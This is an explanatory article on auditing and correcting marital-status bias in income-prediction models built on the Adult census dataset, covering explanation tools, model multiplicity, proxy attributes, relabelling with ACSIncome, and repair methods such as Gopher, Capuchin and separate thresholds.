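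An investigator may also find the right attribute without recognising the fault. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, gave marital status high importance in an Adult model, and calls this "difficult to explain". The paper suggests that the method may exaggerate the most influential attributes. That may be true, but marital status would also be important if the income label included a spouse's income.

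People tend to test what they already suspect. In the classroom exercise described in *FairLay-ML*, most students tried changing the person's race to Black because they thought it would have a large effect. Checking every column in a fixed order, including a random one as a control, would make inspection depend less on such guesses.

### Whether people notice that a model is unfair

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used a model trained on five attributes from the Adult dataset, including sex but not marital status. They presented its income predictions as loan decisions. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

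Each participant saw seven decisions with one type of explanation. One of the seven compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions. Participants answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it. The table gives average scores for the 438 participants, mostly non-experts, in the first part of the study. The perceived-bias score could range from 0 to 28.

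| Explanation | What it displays | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Attribute weights from a simple model fitted around one person | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Each attribute's contribution, as stacked bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Contributions in a coloured table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
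| Individual curves | The score at each value of one attribute | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | If-then rules for the prediction | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who saw individual curves perceived the least bias and trusted the model most. This may be partly because the questions about understanding asked how much each attribute contributed. The first four displays show this directly, but with a curve, readers have to infer it from how much the line rises and falls. When the researchers added the contributions to the curves as numbers, understanding improved substantially, while perceived bias rose slightly and trust fell slightly.

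Another experiment compared two displays of the same biased model. Participants perceived slightly less bias and had slightly more trust with the display that included individual curves than with the simpler one. The simpler display also had no axes, so the curves may not account for the whole difference.

Participants also raised false alarms. When the researchers trained a fairer model that approved men and women at similar rates, trust increased, but some people still called it discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

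Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used an even more obvious case. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% they would have got by predicting that everyone would pass.

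The 83 participants each saw eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group saw little else, and a second also saw accuracy figures. A third saw the accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. It also accepted more of the model's mistakes (89.3% compared with 75.3%). In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. The evidence on fairness ratings is weaker, because the groups differed significantly only on the question about race.

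The profiles of similar candidates resemble the nearest real records in the What-If Tool, but they showed the candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most Black men in the data had passed, so readers could not tell from the profiles that the model would fail all of them. Anyone who receives such a comparison should check whether it shows actual results or predictions.

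Explanations can also make people rely on a model more without helping them predict what it will do. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved the estimates and increased reliance on the model. Ordinary counterfactuals, which give one alternative value per attribute, had no significant effect on either. But no type of explanation made people better at guessing the model's predictions for new houses, and the differences between the types were not statistically significant. The study did not test whether people could detect unfairness.

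Röber and colleagues also cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods test them on users. In a smaller experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people often treated "understandable" decisions as fair.

The participants in the studies by Kaufman, Correll, Röber and their colleagues could only look at explanations that someone else had prepared, so an investigator who can edit records and rerun the model may do better. The results apply more directly to managers, customers or regulators who read the investigator's report. For them, a flip rate stated as a number is probably safer than a page of curves.

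### Equally accurate models can give different answers

Even a competent inspection covers only one model. Other models trained on the same records may be just as accurate but rely on different attributes, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes several forms of it, including differences in the models' predictions and in the fairness criteria they satisfy.

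A small invented dataset illustrates the problem for marital status:

| Group | People | High-income labels |
|---|---|---|
| Married, with a degree | 20 | 16 |
| Married, no degree | 20 | 10 |
| Unmarried, with a degree | 20 | 10 |
| Unmarried, no degree | 40 | 4 |

Four simple models are equally accurate on these 100 people.

| The model predicts high income for | Accuracy | Flip rate when marital status changes |
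|---|---|---|
| Married people | 72% | 100% |
| People with a degree | 72% | 0% |
| People who are married and have a degree | 72% | 40% |
| People who are married or have a degree | 72% | 60% |

The data are the same in every row, with 65% of married people and 23% of unmarried people labeled high-income. But an investigator could report any flip rate from zero to 100%, depending on which model the developer chose.

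Real models trained on Adult vary less than this. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 neural networks that differed only in their random starting values. All were about 84% accurate. In samples of 24 networks, at least two disagreed on 8.7% of the test records. When the networks differed only in which one training record was left out, the figure was 6.3%.

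The researchers also compared the five attributes that most influenced each prediction. For the same person, two networks shared about four of the five on Adult, but little more than one on a German credit dataset. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, including Adult. They also found that similarly accurate networks could give inconsistent explanations, and that averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent. An investigator should therefore be cautious about a flip for one person near the threshold, since another training run might have given that person a different original prediction.

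The importance of marital status seems fairly stable. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) trained 1,000 decision trees on the Adult dataset and considered every random forest that could be made from at least 798 of them. For one person with a high score, education mattered most and being married second most in all these forests. For another person, self-employment raised the score in some forests and lowered it in others. But any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so their results are bound to agree a good deal. A neural network or a boosted-tree model would be a tougher test.

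The paper also examines a woman with a high income but a very low score. The sex column had almost no influence in any of the forests, and the paper suggests that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. That argument overstates the evidence, because the forests also used the marital status and relationship columns, which carry information about sex.

Partial-dependence plots also vary between models. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) trained up to about 20 models on each of 35 datasets and kept those whose error was within 5% of the best model's. They averaged these models' curves and drew a confidence band around the average. In most cases, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the band. On a dataset of wages from the 1988 Current Population Survey, 13 of the 14 models qualified, and 64% of the best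 model's curve lay inside the band.

These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is. The band shows uncertainty about the average curve, not the range of the individual curves, and it narrows as more models are included. If 13 curves were normally distributed around their average, such a band would contain a randomly chosen curve only about 40% of the time. Plotting all 13 curves would show the disagreement more clearly.

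For marital status, an investigator could train several types of model, each from several random starting points, and report the lowest and highest flip rates among models of similar accuracy. The edit should again change the relationship column as well.

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) argues that agreement between the curves of all the good models is strong evidence that the effect belongs to the underlying phenomenon. That conclusion would be unsafe for the Adult dataset, because every model learns from the same labels. If those labels count a spouse's salary, every accurate model will associate marriage with high income. Agreement makes it unlikely that the effect is a quirk of one model, but the effect could still come from a fault in the records.

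### Faults that probing cannot reveal

Suppose surveys in two countries produced exactly the same table of records and labels, but the labels in the first country describe each person's own income, while those of married people in the second include a spouse's income. The same training procedure would give the same model in both countries, with identical counterfactuals, partial-dependence curves and flip rates. Accuracy on held-out records would also be identical, because the second country's held-out labels have the same fault as its training labels. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how each survey defined income.

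The swapped health measurements were a fault of this kind. The engineer found the swap because a second dataset, prepared with different code, happened to be available. The Adult dataset has no second version prepared separately, so tracing its label required the survey's documentation and published totals.

Probing cannot reveal who is missing from a dataset either. An investigator can invent a record for a wife without a job and obtain a score for her, but Adult contains no such people to check the score against. Wexler and colleagues give an example from a US government evaluation of software that classifies gender from photographs. The evaluation used country of origin in place of ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. They suggest that charts of each attribute can help people notice such gaps, but a chart has no bar for a country that isn't in the data,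 so the reader has to know which countries should be there.

Finding an error in a single record also requires outside knowledge. Wachter and colleagues see finding such errors as an important use of counterfactuals, because the people affected by a decision can check the facts behind it. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan can check whether the bank recorded their income correctly. Nobody can do this for the Adult dataset, because its records are anonymous and more than 30 years old.

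Other faults are visible in principle, but a particular probe may miss them. In the invented dataset, one model predicts a high income only for married people with a degree. For an unmarried person without a degree, changing only marital status or only education leaves the prediction the same. Someone who tested only single changes would conclude that marriage made no difference to this person, although it would if the person had a degree. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) warns that when a decision has more than one sufficient reason, counterfactuals can leave out the attribute that makes the model biased. Testing pairs of changes would catch this case, but 14 attributes give 91 pairs and 364 sets of three.

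A developer can also deliberately build a model to look clean under such probes.

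## Correcting the data or the model and testing again

The right fix depends on why the model uses marital status. Deleting a column or moving a threshold without knowing the cause may only hide the effect.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What a repeat test should show |
|---|---|---|
| The label counts a spouse's income | Train on a label that counts only the person's own income | A smaller effect of marriage, with any remainder needing another explanation |
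| Marital status stands in for sex | Decide which attributes the model may use, then remove or alter the others | A smaller gap between men's and women's scores |
| Married people really earn more | Decide whether the prediction should depend on marriage in this use | No effect if the answer is no, otherwise no change |
| A programming error changed the records | Correct the code and rebuild the data | Sensible curves for the affected attribute |

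If several diagnoses apply, it makes sense to correct the code and the labels first. Until the label measures earnings, nobody can judge how large a real difference in earnings is or whether a model should use it.

Even when a pattern is real, analysts still have to decide whether the model should use it. A researcher who estimates average incomes by district might reasonably keep marital status in the model, but a US lender has to consider the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on marital-status discrimination, however accurate the pattern is.

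### Deleting the marital-status column

Deleting marital status and retraining, the most obvious repair, does little by itself on the Adult dataset because the relationship column still lists husbands and wives. Age also helps predict marital status, since Google PAIR's charts show that the share of never-married people falls with age and the share of widowed people rises. Without the relationship column, Cornacchia and colleagues' classifiers still predicted marital status better than chance from six other attributes, including working hours.

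In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), researchers left marital status out of the training data and trained a decision tree to predict income. They then searched the tree for parts that were closely associated with marital status and influenced the predictions. They found a strong proxy in a part that used the relationship column, which they describe as a finer-grained version of marital status. After they removed that column too and retrained, the predictions had only a low association with marital status.

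The same thing happens with sex. In *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), an imaginary bank removes sex from Adult before training a decision tree, but the tree's first split is on relationship. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared several kinds of model with and without the sex column. Neither their accuracy nor the imbalance between men's and women's predictions changed much.

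Removing both marriage columns doesn't make men's and women's scores equal. When Miroshnikov and colleagues retrained their model without those columns, about half the gap remained. An investigator therefore has to check separately whether the new scores still reveal marital status and whether they still differ by sex. The flip test can't be used for either check once the columns are gone.

### Deciding which attributes to permit

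Lenders often sort attributes into green, yellow and red lists without an agreed rule for what makes an attribute red. Sharma (2026) proposes one in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works at the lending company Upstart but presents the method as general research.

The test looks at each value of an attribute and asks how strongly that value points to a group. It compares the share of group members who have the value with the share of other people who have it. In Adult, 61% of men and 15% of women live with a spouse, so that fact is about four times as common among men. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. An attribute counts as a proxy if any of its values, or any range of values for a number, reaches a Bayes factor *B* that the lender has chosen. If the group makes up a share π of the population, this is the same as asking whether the group's share among people with that value reaches

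$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With *B* set to 10, a value would count as indicating women if at least 83% of the people with it are women, and as indicating men if at least 95% are men. The cut-offs differ because Adult contains twice as many men as women. "Husband" and "Wife" would fail at any setting. Married-civ-spouse, with about 89% men, would pass at 10 but fail at 3. Sharma suggests basing *B* on attributes that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores.

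A single cut-off for every group would be easier to explain, but it would treat small groups differently. A required share of 95% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always pass.

An attribute that fails the test can be corrected instead of deleted. Sharma's example is the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping it at some number of years would keep some of the useful information and hide who is oldest. The paper generalizes this with a second model that uses the permitted attributes to correct the failing attribute for each person. This model needs the protected attribute only during training.

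Adult's relationship column allows a simpler change. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* calls removing the column's gender indicators the ideal solution, which would mean merging "Husband" and "Wife" into "Spouse". People's sex would no longer be explicit in the merged value, but 89% of the people who have it would still be men. Sharma's test also examines one attribute at a time, so it can miss attributes that reveal sex only in combination.

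### Replacing the label with ACSIncome

If the labels are faulty, the model needs different ones. Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome to replace Adult, using 1,664,500 records from the 2018 American Community Survey. Its label is based on each person's total personal income. The inclusion rules resemble Adult's, but the $100 minimum also applies to the person's own income. A working wife is therefore included based on her own income, whichever spouse the survey lists first.

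Fairlearn, a software package for fairness research, supplies the 2018 data with incomes in dollars, so users can choose a threshold other than $50,000. About 37% of people in the 2018 data earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult. Always predicting low income would be right for 63.1% of people in the 2018 data, and Ding and colleagues' boosted-tree model was right for 79.7%. Their model for the 1994 data was right more often, at 86.4%, but improved less on always predicting low income.

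The new columns also make the marriage test easier. ACSIncome uses the same relationship value for husbands and wives, so the column doesn't state the person's sex. In many couples, one spouse is the "reference person", to whom the survey relates everyone else in the household. An investigator can change that spouse's marital status to never married without creating a contradiction, because single people can be reference persons too. For the other spouse, the marital-status and relationship columns both still have to change.

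Anyone can check whether the difference in high-income labels between married and never-married people is as large in ACSIncome as in Adult, preferably after raising the ACSIncome threshold until 24% of people are above it. A smaller difference in ACSIncome would be consistent with a faulty label in Adult but would not prove it, because earnings and marriage patterns, as well as the label, changed between 1994 and 2018. Relabelling the March 1994 survey by personal income would isolate the effect of the label.

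ACSIncome does not fix every problem. Marital status and relationship are still among its ten attributes, so a model can use marriage as a proxy for sex or learn a real difference in earnings. It covers only the United States and leaves out people who did no paid work. More records and a later year also did not reduce racial disparities. On the 1994 data, Ding and colleagues' model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. On ACSIncome, the gap was 14.8 points.

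### Using more than one dataset

A researcher who wants to know whether a repair works in general needs several datasets. For this purpose, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) published the FairGround corpus in *Bias Begins with Data*. It contains 44 tables, including Adult, and 136 combinations of a table with one or more sensitive attributes. Because few people can run the whole corpus, they also recommend eight smaller collections. Two contain tables on which fairness methods perform very differently, three have permissive licences, and three cover a wider range of countries. Nearly 60% of the full corpus comes from the United States.

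They then tried seven well-known fairness methods on all 136 combinations, training 5,440 models in total. No method was consistently best, and many of the changes in fairness or performance were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For all seven methods, one predictor of the results was how easily the sensitive attribute could be inferred from the others. A repair that works on a table with weak proxies may therefore do much less on Adult, where the relationship column is a strong proxy.

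Researchers have started to follow this advice, but they still use Adult. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses 36 of FairGround's tables, including Adult and a small version of ACSIncome. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the American Community Survey and 12 from other sources, including Adult. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) combines Adult and ACSIncome with artificial data whose bias the researchers control.

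Artificial data is particularly useful for a suspected label fault because the correct labels are known. An investigator could invent couples and their salaries, label each person once by personal income and once by joint income, and check whether the proposed repair recovers the personal-income labels from the joint-income ones.

### Finding the records behind a bias with Gopher

Sometimes no better label exists, and the developer has to work with the records at hand. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, present Gopher, a program that looks for the groups of training records most responsible for a bias. For a group *S*, responsibility is the proportion of the bias that disappears if the developer removes the group and retrains:

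$$R(S)=\frac{\text{bias before}-\text{bias after removing }S}{\text{bias before}}$$

On Adult, the bias was the difference between the shares of men and women with high-income predictions. Gopher works as follows:

1. List every simple condition, such as "age 45 or over" or "never married", that covers at least a minimum share of the records, usually 5%.
2. Estimate the responsibility of each group from the trained model's mathematics, without retraining.
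3. Combine conditions in pairs, then in threes and so on, keeping a combination only if its responsibility exceeds that of both parts.
4. Divide each group's responsibility by its share of the records, so that small groups with large effects rank highest.
5. Report the top groups, skipping any that overlap too much with a group already on the list.

Pradhan and colleagues then removed the top groups and retrained the model to measure the true effect. The program can also look for a way to reduce the bias by changing a group's records instead of removing them.

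In the Gopher paper's opening example, one of the top three groups on Adult is married men who work less than 40 hours a week for the federal government. The researchers attribute this to the label, which reports household income for married people in a dataset where most married people are men. Their explanation agrees with the evidence from the census documentation, but it came from what they already knew about the label, not from Gopher.

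The groups in the detailed results are mostly unmarried. With a logistic regression, removing women who had never married and were not listed as wives (14.3% of the records) reduced the bias by 19.1%. Removing divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over (9.1% of the records) reduced it by 13.3%. Changing the second group's marital status to married, instead of removing them, reduced it slightly more, by 13.8%.

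That last repair reduces the bias by adding thousands of false marriages to the data. Most of the people it changes to married have low-income labels, so the change weakens the link between marriage and high income. It doesn't correct the labels of husbands whose recorded income includes a wife's salary.

Pradhan and colleagues also mention that removing all the married people, about 47% of the records, eliminates the bias almost completely. This is not strong evidence about marriage, because only about 6% of the remaining people have the high-income label. A model trained on them would predict high income for very few people of either sex, so the gap between the sexes would shrink in any case.

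They say this group is missing from the top of the list because its score is low. But by their formula, a group that covers 47% of the records and accounts for nearly all the bias should score about 2.1, which is higher than the best group they list for Adult, at about 1.8. The likely cause is the estimate in step 2, which becomes less accurate for large groups and, they report, greatly underestimated the effects in a neural network. Someone using Gopher should therefore also retrain the model without each large, simple group in turn, such as all married people. On Adult, this took a little over 10 seconds per group with a small neural network.

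Gopher is more convincing as a way to choose which records to inspect. In another test, the researchers planted records designed to make a model less fair. A standard detector of unusual records found none of them. When the researchers instead clustered the data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records.

### Editing the records with Capuchin

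Two of the researchers who had questioned Adult's label in their work on HypDB also developed a way to repair the data. In *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), the user first makes a value judgment about which attributes are admissible, meaning that sex may influence the prediction through them, and which are inadmissible. For Adult, the researchers made age, education, occupation and working hours admissible and marital status inadmissible.

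Capuchin then adds and removes training records until, among people with the same admissible attributes, the label no longer depends on sex or marital status. The simplest of its methods does this by multiplying shares. Take 100 invented people with the same age, education, occupation and hours, and ignore sex for simplicity:

| | Original records | Repaired records |
|---|---|---|
| Married, high-income label | 40 | 30 |
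| Married, low-income label | 20 | 30 |
| Unmarried, high-income label | 10 | 20 |
| Unmarried, low-income label | 30 | 20 |

Half of the 100 people have the high-income label and 60 are married, so the repaired data needs 0.5 × 60 = 30 married people with that label. Half of the married people and half of the unmarried people then have the label, so marital status no longer helps to predict it. The other methods search for a smaller set of edits that meets this condition exactly or nearly. One of them treats each possible record as a yes-or-no choice and keeps as many of the original choices as it can.

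Salimi and colleagues tested the repairs on Adult with three kinds of model. They measured bias by comparing the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with similar admissible attributes. The most flexible repair removed almost 50% of the bias and reduced accuracy by only 1%. Training on the original data without sex and marital status reduced bias by a similar amount but lowered accuracy much more. The bias remaining after the repairs mostly favoured women, though in most cases it was small enough to be due to chance. The repairs took between 12 and 40 seconds.

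The user has to list every inadmissible attribute. If the user lists marital status but leaves "relationship" admissible, the repair would compare husbands only with other husbands and do little to reduce bias related to marital status.

The repair also does not recover anyone's own income. Suppose that 15 of the 40 married people with high-income labels in the example have them only because of a spouse's salary. With correct labels, 25 of the 60 married people (42%) and 10 of the 40 unmarried people (25%) would be above $50,000. In the repaired data, 50% of each group is above it. The repair has removed a real difference between the groups and left the overall high-income rate at 50% instead of 35%, so a model trained on the repaired data would still predict high income too often.

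The small loss of accuracy should be interpreted with the same caution. Salimi and colleagues did not repair the test records, so they measured accuracy against labels that probably include spouses' salaries. A model could have scored worse by correctly predicting people's own incomes.

### Separate thresholds for men and women

Analysts can also leave the data and the model alone and change only how scores become predictions. In Google PAIR's walkthrough, the model predicts high income for 28% of men and 10% of women. The What-If Tool's demographic parity button searches for separate thresholds for men and women that equalize these rates.

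| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High-income predictions at a threshold of 0.5 | 28% | 10% |
| New threshold | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| High-income predictions at the new threshold | 16% | 16% |

The tool also uses a cost ratio, which the user sets to specify how much worse it is to wrongly predict high income than to miss a high earner. Google PAIR notes that the new thresholds produce many more false negatives among men (high earners whom the model classes as low earners) and many more false positives among women.

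Some of these errors are unavoidable. About 30% of men and 11% of women in Adult have the high-income label. If only 16% of men receive a high-income prediction, the model is wrong for at least 14 in every 100 men and 5 in every 100 women, even if it ranks everybody perfectly. A real model makes further mistakes, and this one was already wrong for about 18% of people before the change.

Other fairness conditions can be met with less loss of accuracy. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) adjusted thresholds by sex on Adult to achieve equal opportunity (equal shares of high earners correctly identified). On new records, the error in meeting this condition fell from 2.79 to 0.43, while accuracy fell only from 85.73% to 85.19%. The adjustment did not reduce the corresponding error between racial groups, which rose slightly from 8.14 to 8.53.

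On ACSIncome, Ding and colleagues used separate thresholds for white and Black people to equalize their rates of high-income predictions. The gap fell from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. The loss of accuracy was less than one point in some states and close to five in others. Thresholds that equalized the rates in one state often didn't in another, but they remained effective from 2014 to 2018. Ding and colleagues suspect that no other method beats adjusted thresholds on their datasets, provided the original model is about as accurate as the data allows.

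Changing the threshold doesn't correct wrong labels, because it can't change the order in which a model ranks people. Imagine a husband who earns $35,000 and scores 0.80 because the training labels counted wives' salaries as part of their husbands' incomes, and a single man who earns $55,000 and scores 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, both receive a high-income prediction, which is right for the single man and wrong for the husband. Raising the threshold to 0.78 may equalize the numbers of men and women predicted to have high incomes, but it changes only the single man's prediction, so both men's predictions are now wrong.

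Separate thresholds also require the decision-maker to know and use each person's sex. Sharma describes using protected attributes to make decisions as disparate treatment, one of the two kinds of discrimination that US law generally recognizes. A lender that adopts separate thresholds to correct a statistical problem could therefore face legal trouble.

### Repeating the test

After any repair, the investigator should run the original test again and compare the two models:

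1. Keep the old model, along with the exact edits and thresholds from the first test.
2. Obtain fresh records. Records that helped someone choose between repairs no longer count as fresh, because the chosen repair may suit them by chance.
3. Make a married and an unmarried version of each person and run both models on both versions.
4. Compare the changes in score, the flip rates, each group's share of high-income predictions and the error rates. Repeat the edit of the random column as a control.
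5. Retrain the new model from several random starting points, to check that the improvement doesn't depend on one training run.
6. Test for effects on other groups, such as older people or racial minorities.

For example, suppose changing marital status flips 19% of predictions in the old model and 6% in a model trained on the same survey with personal-income labels, while changing the random column flips about 2.5% in both. The old label would then explain most of the original effect. The remaining flips could reflect a real difference in earnings, in which case the decision about use would need to be revisited.

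The investigator should judge both models' accuracy against the corrected labels, because a successful correction would look like a loss of accuracy against the old ones. If the new model is trained on ACSIncome, the fresh records should also come from the places where people will use the model, since results vary so much between states.

The repeat test is useful to other people only if they know what changed. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022) describes a compact way to record this. The software picks about 5 to 15 rows from a table and draws them before and after each preparation step, with colours for added, deleted and edited data. The developer writes a caption for each step explaining what happened and why. The software can choose the rows so that every step affects at least one of them, which also makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

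In one case, they prepared the 2015 American Community Survey data for California in several ways. With Ding and colleagues' usual inclusion rules, 43.8% of women had incomes above $36,000. When they also included people with little or no income or no working hours, the figure dropped to 29.4% at the same threshold. Someone comparing models from before and after that change could mistake the effect of a different population for the effect of a repair.

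The written record for the marital status case should list the survey field behind the old and new labels, the rules for including people, the attributes removed or merged, and the number of records each step affected. It should give the reason for each decision and name the person who made it, especially for value judgments such as whether it is acceptable for sex to affect income through working hours. It should also list the repairs that the team tried and abandoned, because a result chosen from ten attempts is weaker evidence than the same result from a single attempt.
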